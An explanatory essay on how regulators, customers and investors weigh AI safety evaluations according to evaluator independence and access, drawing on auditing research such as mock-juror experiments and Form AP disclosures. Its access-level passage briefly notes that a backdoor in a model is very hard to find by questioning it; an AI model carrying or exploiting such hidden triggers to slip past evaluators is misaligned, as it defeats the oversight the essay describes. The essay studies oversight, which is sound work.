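# How regulators, customers and investors weigh AI safety evaluations by who performed them and from how far away

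## Who evaluates AI systems, and what distance can change

An AI safety evaluation is a test or review of whether an AI system, or the way its developer runs it, could cause serious harm. Evaluators check, for example, whether a language model can help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Some give the model tasks and score its responses. Others read the developer's test records and judge whether they support the conclusions. Both kinds of evaluator produce a report, and most people who rely on it took no part in the evaluation and cannot repeat it.

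A regulator has to decide whether an AI developer has met its legal duties and whether to look further. A customer, such as a hospital or a bank, decides whether to use the system and under what restrictions. An investor decides whether to put money into the company, and at what price. The weight of an evaluation is how much it affects any of these decisions, so even a well-run evaluation has no weight if nobody acts on it.

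### The evaluators

The developer usually tests first. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, internal teams typically measure whether a model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold and, if it has, whether its safeguards work well enough. These teams know the system better than any outsider, but they are paid by the company that wants to release it. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, the US government agency for telecommunications and information policy, describes internal evaluation as more mature than independent evaluation but unlikely to be enough, because companies may be more forgiving of themselves than an outsider would be.

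A developer can also bring in a commercial firm, which normally charges a fee. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, works with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The same report names two nonprofits that evaluate Anthropic's models and practices: METR, known for measuring what AI systems can do on their own, and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have probed the safeguards of OpenAI and Anthropic, using details of those safeguards that the companies do not publish.

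Public documents can describe several kinds of work as "external testing", so a reader who sees an outsider's name on a report learns little about what the outsider did. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes confirmation, in which the outsider re-runs the developer's tests or checks its reasoning, from robustness work, in which the outsider applies its own methods. In a third category, supplementation, the outsider provides expertise the developer lacks. For example, a virologist might design a test for the developer's internal use. The virologist may improve the test a great deal without checking any of the developer's safety claims.

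### Three kinds of distance

An evaluator can be "remote" from a developer in organisation, location or access. SecureBio's reviewers are organisationally remote from Anthropic because they work for a separately managed organisation. An evaluator in London who tests a Californian company's model is geographically remote. A researcher who can use only the chatbot sold to the public is remote in access, even if she lives near the developer.

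An evaluator can easily be distant from a developer in one of these ways and close in the others. A developer's own employee on another continent is only geographically distant. An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the developer with nearly as much access as an employee, is organisationally separate but otherwise close. Several kinds of distance can also combine, as when a developer hires an evaluator that subcontracts part of the job to a firm abroad, and that firm can access the model only over the internet.

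Different kinds of distance can weaken an evaluation in different ways. Poor access limits what an evaluator can find, while organisational distance mainly affects what the evaluator is willing to say afterwards. Geography has no such direct effect, because two testers with the same access can run the same test from the next room or from another hemisphere. It matters indirectly, for example by affecting whether the evaluator can talk to staff in person and whether the law lets a foreigner in at all.

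### From the public model to a desk in the building

Evaluators with the least access get none before release and test the same product as the public. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe three drawbacks in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The product's filters can hide what the underlying model can do, query limits can leave too few trials for sound statistics, and any danger the evaluator finds has already reached the public.

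With black-box access before release, the next level up, the evaluator sends queries and reads answers without seeing inside the model. The developer can make this access more informative by switching off the filters, supplying a variant not trained to refuse harmful requests, and showing the model's chain of thought (the text in which it works through a problem before answering). An evaluator with all three can often tell whether a model is unable to do something or is refusing to. But evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the result depends heavily on how good their questions are.

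Grey-box access gives an evaluator a partial view of the model's workings. She might see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word, which gives a more precise measurement than counting answers over many runs. She might also fine-tune the model (train it further on her own data) to bring out abilities that ordinary questioning doesn't reveal. White-box access gives her a full view, including the model's internal signals as it processes text and the gradients, which show how its output would shift if something inside it changed. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments on openly available models in which such methods uncovered harmful behaviour that questioning had missed. As of January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model, so the case for white-box access rests on evidence from models that anyone can download.

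The evaluator also needs time and information, such as the make-up of the training data, the developer's own test results and the design of the safeguards. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three levels, each with a minimum of 20 business days: AL1 (black-box access and minimal information), AL2 (grey-box access and substantial information) and AL3 (white-box access and comprehensive information). They think AL1 may be enough for a minor update and reserve AL3 for cases such as a leap in capability or a release decision that depends on the result. More access, information or time does not fully make up for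 a lack of another. For example, a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how the model behaves, is very hard to find by questioning the model, even for an evaluator with full documentation.

None of this strictly requires the evaluator to travel. A developer can let her run any analysis she likes on its own servers without handing over a copy of the model. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) call this arrangement "de facto white-box" in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*. It carries security risks, because an evaluator may fall for a phishing email or leave an access key somewhere public, and a hostile government may attack the connection to steal the model. It is also hard for the evaluator to confirm from a distance that she is testing the real model and not a safer substitute, though checking a cryptographic fingerprint of the model solves this problem. Other remedies were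 less ready when Tlaie and Farrell wrote. They considered computing on encrypted data far from usable with modern language models, and they did not know whether secure enclaves, which shield a computation even from the machine's operator, could handle models of that size.

They preferred on-site evaluation because the developer keeps full control over who can access what, but they thought it impractical as a general rule across borders. Governments may treat foreign inspectors as an intrusion or as spies, and AI has no counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites around the world. They made an exception for voluntary visits, which developers have since begun to arrange. Six METR employees now have office space and company hardware at Anthropic. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, though Mowshowitz (2026), in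 *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that the assessors had less access than an employee.

Evaluators who work inside a company can also examine more than the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the finished model, shortly before release, come too late for some of the worst risks, which can arise while the company is already using the model internally. Much also depends on things outside the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use of it and what staff do when an alarm goes off. Apollo has a stake in this conclusion because it is an evaluator that wants to be embedded, but the argument still seems right, since querying a model can't show whether anyone reads the monitoring logs.

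Evaluators who work on site can still have less access in some respects than those who work remotely. METR's team at Anthropic may not see the architecture of the models. An evaluator abroad with white-box access could in principle know more about the network itself, though much less about the company.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

The standard terms for describing an evaluator's independence come from accounting. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, in force since 2001, sets out two tests. Independence in fact is a state of mind in which the auditor is objective and unbiased. Independence in appearance depends on whether a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor is capable of impartial judgement. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) joins the two tests with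 an "or", so an auditor who fails either one does not count as independent.

The SEC wanted auditors to be independent in both fact and appearance because nobody can directly observe an auditor's state of mind. Investors go by what they can see, and those who doubt an auditor's independence take little comfort from its opinion and are far less likely to invest. An honest auditor has therefore done only part of the job if no one believes it. Under the appearance test, only the doubts of reasonable, informed people count. Most readers of an AI evaluation are not informed in that sense. They may not know who paid for it, who picked the evaluator or who could make cuts to the report, so they may trust it more or less than a reasonable, informed person would.

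*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Those conditions leave open who selects the evaluators, and unnamed experts cited by NDTV see a problem with Anthropic and OpenAI choosing who reviews them.

Independence and knowledge of the system often conflict, and accounting research offers a fairly precise explanation. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) summarises an argument by the economist Linda DeAngelo. An auditor spends the first year learning how a client works, often at a loss, and earns the money back in later years, when the same audit costs less to perform. If the client leaves, the auditor loses those later profits. So the more an auditor has invested in understanding a client, the more easily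 the client can threaten it. DeAngelo argues that reputation counters this pressure, because a large firm that covers for one client risks losing all the others. Simunic and Stein were not fully persuaded, and noted that no data had yet shown a significant learning curve in auditing.

An embedded AI evaluator could face a version of this even without fees, because its knowledge depends on access that the developer can withdraw. But closer access can also make an evaluator more independent. An evaluator with shallow access has to trust much of what the developer says. Charnock and colleagues mention a case in which OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. An evaluator who can read the internal results does not need that assurance, and one who can re-run tests at will makes it harder for a developer to show only its best runs.

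Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, an evaluator must have expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. An evaluator with expertise and access is more likely to find a danger, and one who is also independent and free to publish is more likely to tell others about it.

### A worked example of weight

DeAngelo defined the quality of an audit as the probability that the auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, count this among the two most cited definitions in the field. It also applies fairly well to AI evaluations.

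The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose one AI system in ten is dangerous and every safe system gets a clean report. An in-house team finds 90% of dangers but, under pressure from the company, reports only 60% of those it finds. An outside contractor with less access finds 60% of dangers and reports 90% of those.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 systems, 100 are dangerous. The in-house team finds 90 of the 100 but reports only 54, so 46 dangerous systems get a clean report. The 900 safe systems also get clean reports, so the chance that a system with a clean report is dangerous is 46 out of 946, or 4.9%. The contractor finds only 60 dangerous systems but reports 54 of them, so the chance is the same. The table adds a distant evaluator, which is very honest but finds very few of the dangerous systems, and an embedded evaluator.

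| Evaluator | Finds a danger | Reports a danger it has found | Finds and reports | Dangerous systems with a clean report, per 100 | Chance of danger after a clean report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-house team | 90% | 60% | 54% | 46 | 4.9% |
| Contractor | 60% | 90% | 54% | 46 | 4.9% |
| Distant evaluator | 30% | 95% | 28.5% | 71.5 | 7.4% |
| Embedded evaluator | 90% | 90% | 81% | 19 | 2.1% |

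In general, let *p* be the chance of danger beforehand, *d* the chance that the evaluator finds a danger that exists, and *r* the chance that it reports a danger it has found. After a clean report the chance of danger is

*p*(1 − *dr*) / [*p*(1 − *dr*) + (1 − *p*)].

Simunic and Stein use the same formula for a clean audit opinion, but with a single number, the power of the auditor's tests, in place of *dr*. In one of their cases, a power of 90% reduces a prior of 20% to about 2%. They left out reporting because they expected honesty to vary little between firms, since an auditor who hides a known error commits fraud and may go to prison. That reasoning depends on accounting law, and there is no reason to assume it holds for AI evaluators.

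Since *d* and *r* enter only as a product, a reader should weigh the chance of finding a danger multiplied by the chance of reporting it. In this example, it is a mistake to trust the contractor over the in-house team because the contractor is independent, or the in-house team over the contractor because the team knows the system. An evaluator reduces the remaining risk more by improving whichever of the two chances is lower. If the distant evaluator reported every danger it found, the risk would fall only from 7.4% to 7.2%, but if it instead got enough access to find 60% of dangers, the risk would fall to 4.6%. For the in-house team, finding every danger would lower the risk from 4.9% to 4.3%, while reporting 90% of the dangers it finds would lower it to 2.1%.

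The risk that remains after a clean report also depends on how common dangerous systems are. If half of all systems were dangerous, a clean report from the in-house team or the contractor would still leave about a 32% chance that the system was dangerous. In auditing, Simunic and Stein similarly concluded that people want a more powerful test when they are more suspicious to begin with or have more to lose.

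In practice, the sums are more complicated. Real evaluators raise false alarms, so readers must discount bad news as well as good. The two chances may also depend on each other. In its report, NTIA warns that pressure on companies to open their self-assessments to outsiders can make those assessments less rigorous, which would mean a higher *r* but a lower *d*. Readers also often have more than one report. Clean reports from both the in-house team and the contractor would together leave a risk of 2.3%, nearly as low as the embedded evaluator's, but only if each misses dangers for reasons unrelated to the other's. If the contractor just repeats the developer's tests, the second report adds much less.

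These percentages affect how much an investor will offer. Simunic and Stein imagine a buyer who wants half of a company that is worth $100,000 if its accounts are true and $80,000 if they are false, and who puts the chance of false accounts at 30%. Half of the company's expected value is $47,000. But an owner who knows the accounts are true would refuse that price, since half the company is then worth $50,000, and only an owner with false accounts would accept. So the buyer offers $40,000. A $3,000 audit that cuts the chance of false accounts to 10% raises the offer to $47,500. An honest owner will pay for the audit, provided the buyer believes the auditor.

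The buyer has no direct way to know whether to rely on an evaluation. Simunic and Stein point out that outsiders cannot watch an audit, and that an auditor's own description of its work proves nothing, so people rely on the auditor's name. Christensen, Glover and colleagues (2016) found that investors put more weight than auditors do on what goes into an audit when they define its quality. Readers of an AI evaluation are in the same position but have less to go on, because most evaluators have short records. They cannot see *d* or *r*, but they can often see whether the evaluator belonged to the company and which country it worked from, although the country does not appear in the formula.

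## Mock jurors judging audit work that was outsourced or sent abroad

Accounting researchers have run experiments on how people react to which firm did the work and in which country. *Location of Audit Task Impact on Audit Risk and Quality* (Didia, Mayse and Ofori-Mensah, 2022) describes how large American accounting firms often hand off parts of their audits. Some tasks go to smaller firms in the US. Others go overseas, mostly to India, either to an unrelated company or to a centre that the accounting firm owns and staffs. Passing work to a separate firm is outsourcing and passing it to another country is offshoring, so a firm can do either without the other. An experiment that varies both can show whether people object to the separate firm, the foreign country or the combination.

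Most of these experiments use mock jurors, people eligible for jury service who read about a lawsuit over a failed audit and decide what the lead firm, which signed the audit, should pay. Jurors' views matter to accounting firms because lawsuits are expensive. *Drivers of juror's malpractice assessments in auditor litigation involving offshoring and overtime* (Chambers, Reckers and Reinstein, 2020) cites an estimate that lawsuits cost audit firms roughly 15% of their 2008 revenues.

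### Another firm or another country

In *An Examination Of The Legal Liability Associated With Outsourcing And Offshoring*, Lyubimov, Arnold and Sutton (2013) gave mock jurors a case about a failed audit and varied who had done the faulty work and where. The work came from either another office of the lead firm or a separate firm, in either the lead firm's own country or India. The researchers chose India because it did more outsourced audit work for North American firms than any other country. The jurors set compensatory damages, which repay what the plaintiffs lost, and punitive damages, which are added to punish conduct that the jurors find especially bad.

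Jurors awarded higher compensatory damages when the work was outsourced to a separate firm than when another office of the lead firm did it. For punitive damages, the effect of using a separate firm depended on the country where the work was done. When the failure happened at another domestic office of the lead firm, the least remote of the four arrangements, jurors set higher punitive damages than Lyubimov and colleagues had expected.

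That result is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that jurors punish auditors more when the work is done farther away, and other people's summaries of the experiment tend to omit it. Didia and colleagues, for instance, conclude from the experiment that jurors punish audit failures heavily, "especially when the work is offshored".

*The Effects of Offshoring Audit Tasks on Jurors' Evaluations of Damage Awards* (Daugherty, Dickins and Fennema, 2014) provides the better evidence for an effect of country alone. The study varied where the auditor's staff performed a task and how much professional judgement it required. Potential jurors awarded greater damages when the work was done in India than when it was done in the US, and the level of judgement made no difference. This is a problem for accounting firms, which have argued that the tasks they send abroad are trivial and that offshoring frees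 local staff for more advanced work. If these jurors are typical, a firm that sends only simple tasks abroad will face damages as large as one that sends difficult tasks.

Both experiments used India as the only foreign location, so neither isolates distance. Didia and colleagues mention a scheme that separates geographic distance from cultural, political and economic distance, and India is far from the US on all four. An experiment on geography alone would need something like an audit led from New York with work done in either Toronto or Los Angeles, since Toronto is abroad but much nearer to New York than Los Angeles is. Daugherty and colleagues caution that their result may not hold for other countries. A Californian jury or regulator may therefore react differently to an evaluator in London than these jurors did to an office in India.

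### Imagining the audit done differently

The proposed explanation is counterfactual reasoning, or thinking about how an event could have turned out otherwise. According to norm theory in psychology, people react more strongly to a bad outcome when something unusual led to it, because they can easily imagine the usual course of events instead. A driver who crashes after taking an unfamiliar road home will think she should have gone her usual way, even though crashes happen there too. Similarly, a juror who learns that a firm sent the work to India can easily picture the firm's own staff doing it and catching the error. The easier this is to picture, the more avoidable the failure seems and the more the juror blames the firm.

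Chan and Song (2020), in *Insight into the process of responsibility judgment of an audit failure*, tested part of this chain without varying who did the work. They had participants think about how the failure could have been avoided before asking them about responsibility. This changed how strongly participants' sense of the auditor's control affected what they thought had caused the failure. Their view of the cause then affected how responsible they held the firm.

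*How Following Regulatory Guidance Can Increase Auditors' Litigation Risk Exposure* also draws on norm theory, in an experiment on audits of companies with many sites. The US audit regulator had told auditors to rely on a client's internal auditors in such audits if they were competent and objective. Jurors could still judge an auditor more negligent for doing so. Official approval evidently does not make an arrangement seem normal to jurors who have just learned that it failed.

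To explain the unexpected punitive awards, Lyubimov and colleagues suggest that a failure at a nearby office of the same firm is harder to understand because the office is so close. Jurors may think "if only they had kept it" when the work went far away. That thought is unavailable when the work stayed close, but "if only they had checked it" may come more easily, since checking would have been so simple. This seems plausible, but it explains a result that the researchers had not predicted. A theory in which blame can rise whether the work is near or far also needs a way to predict which thought will be stronger.

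Two doctoral theses offer some evidence that jurors consider what the lead firm could control. Fu (2022), in *Jurors' Liability Assignment Under Group Audit Failures*, asked people eligible for jury service to judge a failed audit in which a component auditor had done part of the work. When the lead firm argued that it had limited control over the component auditor, participants assigned less liability if that auditor came from outside the lead firm's network (the group of affiliated firms to which it belongs), but not if the auditor belonged to the network.

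*When assuming less responsibility backfires* (Cao, 2020) examined the choice American lead firms have between taking responsibility for the whole audit and dividing it with the other firm. Dividing responsibility reduced the lead firm's liability when the failure was in the other firm's part of the audit, but increased it when the failure was in the lead firm's own part.

Handing work to a separate firm could increase blame by giving jurors a decision to object to, but it could also reduce blame by weakening their sense that the lead firm could have prevented the error. In the experiment by Lyubimov and colleagues, the first effect was apparently stronger for compensatory damages. This may not hold everywhere, particularly where the lead firm has openly said which parts of the work it is not responsible for.

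Jurors may also award more because they dislike outsiders. Gies College of Business (2025), in advice to auditors based on research into audit litigation, warns that jurors with a strong hometown bias are more likely to side with a local company than with an audit firm from elsewhere. Such jurors could favor the local company without imagining an alternative audit. India was the only foreign location in the experiments, so higher awards for work done there could reflect prejudice, counterfactual reasoning or both.

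Some evidence suggests that prejudice does not always affect how much professionals rely on someone's work. *Implicit Attitudes and U.S. Tax Professionals’ Reliance on Offshore Tax Professionals’ Recommendations* found that American tax professionals had strong negative implicit attitudes towards Indian people, yet relied on Indian work about as much as on American work and evaluated it similarly. But they had the work in front of them and the training to assess it, unlike jurors and most readers of an AI safety evaluation.

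Chambers and colleagues found that mock jurors with more managerial experience interpreted offshoring more favourably, which the researchers attributed to managers' habit of thinking about goals. The finding would also fit norm theory, since managers are more likely to have seen colleagues send work abroad and to find it ordinary. If that explanation is right, the penalty should shrink as the practice spreads. *Common considerations for outsourcing and offshoring* (2024), from the British accountancy body ICAEW, describes the outsourcing of bookkeeping, payroll and accounts preparation as embedded in the way firms of all sizes do business. The two main juror experiments are more than a decade old, and jurors today may find such arrangements less strange.

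### Loan officers deciding whether to lend

Bank loan officers resemble AI customers and investors more than jurors do, because they read audited accounts before anything has gone wrong and then decide whether to risk the bank's money. Didia, Mayse and Randle (2018), in *The Effects of Outsourcing and Offshoring of Independent Audit Procedures*, gave loan officers the same four combinations of firm and country that the jurors had judged. Neither outsourcing nor offshoring, separately or together, affected how reliable the loan officers found the financial statements or their loan decisions. The experiment may have missed a small effect, but it bears more directly than any other result in this line of research on how much weight people give an evaluation, because it measured a decision.

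In the later study, Didia, Mayse and Ofori-Mensah asked about opinions instead. They recruited 151 loan officers through Qualtrics, a survey company, and had them read a short text about outsourcing and offshoring. The loan officers rated the average risk of an audit under each of the four arrangements from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), then its average quality on the same scale. The table gives the mean ratings.

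| Who does part of the audit | Risk | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another US office of the same firm | 3.73 | 4.19 |
| A separate US firm | 4.01 | 4.32 |
| An overseas office of the same firm | 4.32 | 4.25 |
| A separate overseas firm | 4.74 | 4.18 |

Each step up in risk was statistically significant. Averaged over the other factor, moving the work overseas added about 0.66 points to the risk rating, nearly twice the 0.35 or so added by moving it to a separate firm. The gap between the first row and the last is about one point, or roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is sizeable. Most of it is the sum of these two effects, with only a small extra penalty for the combination. The largest difference between any two quality ratings was only about a tenth of a standard deviation, well within what chance could produce.

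It is odd for risk to rise while quality stays the same. In auditing, risk usually means the chance that an auditor approves accounts with a serious error, and higher quality in DeAngelo's sense reduces that chance. Didia and colleagues think the loan officers saw the added risk but trusted auditors to take enough care to make up for it. The loan officers may also have understood "risk" more broadly, to include problems such as a leak of the client's data, which is a common worry about offshoring. Or seeing four arrangements side by side may have prompted them to rank the arrangements by risk, though they would then probably have ranked them by quality too.

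The questions came from Lyubimov and colleagues, whose potential jurors expected the best and least risky work from another domestic office of the lead firm, and the worst and riskiest from a separate firm abroad. The jurors and loan officers agreed about risk but not about quality. The loan officers' familiarity with audits may explain the difference, since 92% of them said they knew at least something about auditing. They knew less about offshoring, and 58 of the 151 said they were not at all knowledgeable about it.

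Didia and colleagues describe earlier research in which finance chiefs and controllers wanted the savings from offshored audit work but worried about what the public would think. The loan officers' responses in the 2018 experiment suggest that companies may be more worried about lenders than they need to be.

### Blame after a failure and trust before one

Jurors know that the audit failed, whereas a regulator or customer reading a clean AI safety evaluation has to estimate how likely it is to have missed something. *The influence of outcome knowledge on judges and jurors’ evaluations* (Lowe and Reckers, 2006) reviews research in which knowing the outcome consistently affects how people evaluate an auditor's decisions. *Evidence on how different interventions affect juror assessment of auditor legal culpability* (Brown, Majors and Peecher, 2020) likewise notes that jurors judge audit firms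 too harshly once fraud emerges after a clean opinion.

In Fu's other experiment, some participants knew the outcome of the audit and others did not. Those who knew it showed hindsight bias, the tendency to think that one could have seen the outcome coming, and the bias was stronger when the component auditor belonged to the lead firm's network. So part of the blame that falls on a closely connected auditor comes only from knowing about the failure. Someone deciding beforehand whether to rely on that auditor would not have this reason to mark it down.

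People can even heavily blame an auditor they trust. The potential jurors in the experiment by Lyubimov and colleagues expected the best work from another domestic office of the lead firm, but punished its failure more than the researchers had predicted. Treating the punitive awards as a measure of distrust would misjudge that office. An embedded AI evaluator could be misjudged in the same way. If it misses fewer dangers than a distant evaluator, as in the earlier worked example, each miss will be harder to understand and might cause more outrage, even though its clean reports deserve more trust.

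Expecting blame might still influence people's decisions beforehand. A hospital manager may avoid relying on a distant evaluator, even if she believes it does good work, because she can imagine having to explain the choice after an accident. The finance chiefs who worried about public opinion had a similar concern. None of the experiments measured whether such worries change what people accept, but regulators have particular reason to worry, since they may have to approve an arrangement and later investigate it.

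The juror results also apply to only some AI evaluations. An audit firm is already outside the company it audits, so outsourcing a task adds distance without adding independence. The closest equivalent in AI is a lead evaluator subcontracting work to another firm. By contrast, when a developer outsources its internal testing, the outside firm may be more willing than the developer's own staff to report what it finds. The mock jurors in these experiments did not have to weigh that advantage against the distance.

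Real lawsuits give a partial check on the mock ones. McCombs School of Business' *For Divided Audit Disclosure, Benefits Can Outweigh Risks* describes a study of companies that had to restate their accounts, which often prompts investors to sue. Shareholders sued 17% of the companies whose lead auditor had disclosed a division of responsibility with another firm, against 25% of the rest. When shareholders sued, they named 5% of the auditors who had divided responsibility and 14% of those who had not. This agrees with Cao's finding about failures in the other firm's part of an audit, and suggests that openly involving a second firm can protect the first. But the companies were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so those with divided audits may have differed in other ways that made a lawsuit less likely.

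## Investors learning which firms took part in an audit

The researchers told the mock jurors and loan officers who had done the audit work, but until 2017, investors in American companies usually had no way to find out. The lead firm signed the audit report alone, and auditing standards barred it from mentioning another firm's help unless the two had formally divided responsibility. The rule was meant to keep readers from misjudging how much responsibility the lead firm was taking.

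Not knowing which firms took part in an audit could matter a good deal to investors. *Do U.S. Investors Value Foreign Component Auditors?* (Chen and Conaway, 2022) cites figures from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator of public company auditors. About 80% of audits of Fortune 500 companies involve auditors from more than one country, and foreign firms can account for as much as half of the hours. The Journal of Accountancy reports a case, described by a PCAOB official, in which an American firm signed the report although a Chinese firm that the PCAOB could not inspect had done at least 90% of the audit.

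### What Form AP discloses

In 2017 the PCAOB began requiring the lead firm to file Form AP for every audit of a public company. According to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Improving the Transparency of Audits* (2016), the form names the engagement partner, who is in charge of the audit, and every other accounting firm that did at least 5% of the audit hours. For each of these firms, it gives the city and country of its headquarters and its share of the hours. For firms below 5%, it gives only how many there were and their combined share.

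Suppose the lead firm does 78% of the hours, a Brazilian firm does 12% and five other firms do 2% each. The form names the Brazilian firm and reports the other five as a group that did 10% of the hours.

The PCAOB chose a 5% threshold after its staff looked at more than 100 audits of larger companies. At that level, the form would usually name one or two other firms, which would account for most of the work done outside the lead firm. Others had suggested 3%, 10% and 20%. The form counts hours rather than fees because pay varies so much between countries that fees would understate the work done in low-wage ones.

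Form AP usually doesn't show when an offshore service centre did audit work, one of the arrangements that worried the loan officers, because the form covers accounting firms and these centres usually aren't accounting firms. In 2013 the PCAOB proposed that lead firms disclose how much of an audit such workers did in each country, but it dropped the idea after most commenters objected. The form now attributes the hours to the accounting firm that ordered the work. If an American firm sends 20% of an audit to a service centre in India, the form shows those hours as the American firm's own.

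Some of the forms are also wrong. PCAOB's *Audit Focus Form AP* lists common errors in audits of smaller companies, including misreporting whether another firm passed the 5% threshold. According to CFO Brew's *PCAOB to auditors check your work* (2025), auditors have also miscalculated each firm's hours. Even identifying which firm a person works for can be hard. PCAOB's *Staff Guidance* (2021) revised its description of secondments, in which one firm lends staff to another, to cover people who do the work remotely.

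### Little trading when the forms came out

Form AP is useful to researchers partly because of its deadline. The lead firm must file it within 35 days after the audit report first appears in an SEC filing, or within 10 days if the company is about to go public. The PCAOB wanted shareholders to have the information before they voted on whether to keep the auditor, and about 98% of annual meetings are held at least 35 days after the date of the audit report.

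Form AP tends to come out separately from the company's annual report and earnings, so researchers can attribute unusual trading around its filing date to the form with some confidence. If all three came out on the same morning, researchers couldn't tell which had moved the share price.

Doxey, Lawson and colleagues (2021), in *Do Investors Care Who Did the Audit?*, did this for the first three years of the requirement, using three measures. The first was trading volume, which should rise if investors learn something worth acting on. The second was the absolute abnormal return, which is the size of a share's price change, up or down, beyond what would normally be expected. It ignores direction because a second audit firm could be good or bad news. The second firm might know the local business better than the lead firm does, or it might make the audit harder to coordinate. The third was the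 bid–ask spread, the gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell a share, which can change when the public learns something that only a few people knew.

None of the three showed much response. An average over thousands of routine filings could hide a reaction to a few alarming ones, so the researchers also looked at cases where the PCAOB had found deficiencies in a component auditor's work. They found no significant response there. *Do Investors Care Who Did the Audit?*, on CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes an early version of the study, which tested cases where outside firms did an unusually large share of the audit and cases where the outside firm was in a country that did not admit PCAOB inspectors. Trading did not spike in those cases.

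### Falling prices after an earlier disclosure

Investors had reacted to a narrower disclosure some years before. Accounting firms that audited no public companies of their own still had to file an annual report, called Form 2, with the PCAOB. They listed in it any public company's audit in which they had played a substantial role, meaning roughly a fifth of the work or more. Investors could read these filings to learn which of these firms had done a large part of a company's audit.

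Dee, Lulseged and Zhang (2015) found in *Who Did the Audit?* that share prices fell significantly when companies first appeared on these lists. Share prices did not react for similar companies that did not appear, or for companies appearing for a second or third time.

Investors also seemed to trust the companies' accounts less afterwards. A company's share price normally rises when it announces higher profits than expected, and it rises further if investors believe the figure. Accounting researchers call the strength of this link the earnings response coefficient. Dee and colleagues found that it declined for companies appearing for the first time but not for the comparison companies. This is about as direct a measure as the stock market provides of how much weight investors give audited figures, since they had the same kind of audited number and acted on it less.

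*Study calls for audit transparency* (2015) suggests that some offshore auditors have the expertise to do the job but may not understand the American system of auditing and regulation. It also points out that the PCAOB may never have inspected these firms.

Dee, Zhang and Lulseged (2020), in *Audit Quality and Disclosures of Less-Experienced Participating Audit Firms in PCAOB Filings*, say that their results do not readily extend beyond less-experienced firms. Their sample does not represent component auditors in general. A large Brazilian firm that belongs to a global network and audits public companies itself would appear on Form AP but not in the sample.

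### News about whether the regulator can inspect

Chen and Conaway studied announcements about whether foreign governments would allow PCAOB inspections. US law subjects foreign auditors of American-listed companies to these inspections, but some governments have refused to let the inspectors in, citing conflicts with their own laws or their sovereignty. Others refused at first and later relented. Each announcement changed what investors could assume about the oversight of auditors in that country, but not who had done the audits.

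The announcements ran from 2010 to 2018, and for most of that time no public record showed which foreign firms had worked on which audits. Chen and Conaway therefore built two samples of American multinationals. For one, they used the subsidiary lists in companies' annual reports and assumed that a company with large operations in a country probably used an auditor there. This sample covered many companies but must have included some wrongly. For the other, they used Form AP filings from 2017 onwards, which were more precise but covered fewer companies.

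Share prices fell by an average of 0.43% around news that a country had denied access, and rose by 0.72% around news that it had granted access. For the average company, that was a loss of $45 million and a later gain of $75 million. Prices also rose when a foreign component auditor received a clean inspection report, and fell when one failed to fix problems in its quality controls.

The figures for access are hard to attribute to audits alone, because news that a country has refused inspectors affects every company with operations there at the same time. Chen and Conaway subtracted the movement of the whole market, but this doesn't remove the effect of other news about that country. A refusal might be a sign of worsening relations with the US, for example, which could hurt these companies even if their audits were perfect. Prices moved the other way when access improved, which supports the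 audit explanation, but better relations could explain that too. The reactions to inspection reports are more convincing because each report concerns a particular audit firm.

### Why the findings differ

The three studies are consistent if share prices respond to surprises. Investors can usually guess that a company with factories in Germany has a German auditor, so a form that confirms it gives them little reason to trade.

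When investors can guess who took part in an audit, the share price moves less once they find out. For example, 80% of Fortune 500 audits involve auditors from more than one country. Suppose investors would value a company 0.5% lower if they knew its audit was one of these (the 0.5% is invented). Before the form appears, the price already reflects an 80% chance, so it is 0.4% lower than it would be if investors were sure that no foreign auditor had taken part. A form that names a foreign auditor lowers the price by only another 0.1%, while a form that shows there was none raises it by 0.4%. Across all the companies, these changes average to zero, even though every investor cares about foreign auditors. Real investors also know where a company operates, so they would guess better and react less.

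The Form 2 disclosures were harder to guess. Few investors would have expected a firm with no public clients to have done a fifth of an audit, so most of the price drop came when they found out. By the second or third disclosure they already knew, which would explain why prices no longer moved.

In Chen and Conaway's study, the surprise was about inspection. To react to it, investors needed to know only that a company probably had an auditor in the country concerned, not the auditor's name. If their reactions came from concern about audits, investors must have been guessing which companies had such auditors well before Form AP existed.

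This also helps explain an apparent contradiction. Doxey and colleagues found no reaction to forms that revealed an auditor in a country closed to inspectors, while Chen and Conaway found that closure itself lowered prices. The PCAOB publishes information about which countries deny it access, so investors could have marked down companies with large operations there before the forms came out.

Investors may have shown little reaction in the first three years partly because they didn't read the forms. Investor groups had asked for the names to appear in the audit report, and they accepted a separate form in a PCAOB database as second best. But inattention is probably not the whole explanation, because prices reacted to Form 2, which was even more obscure.

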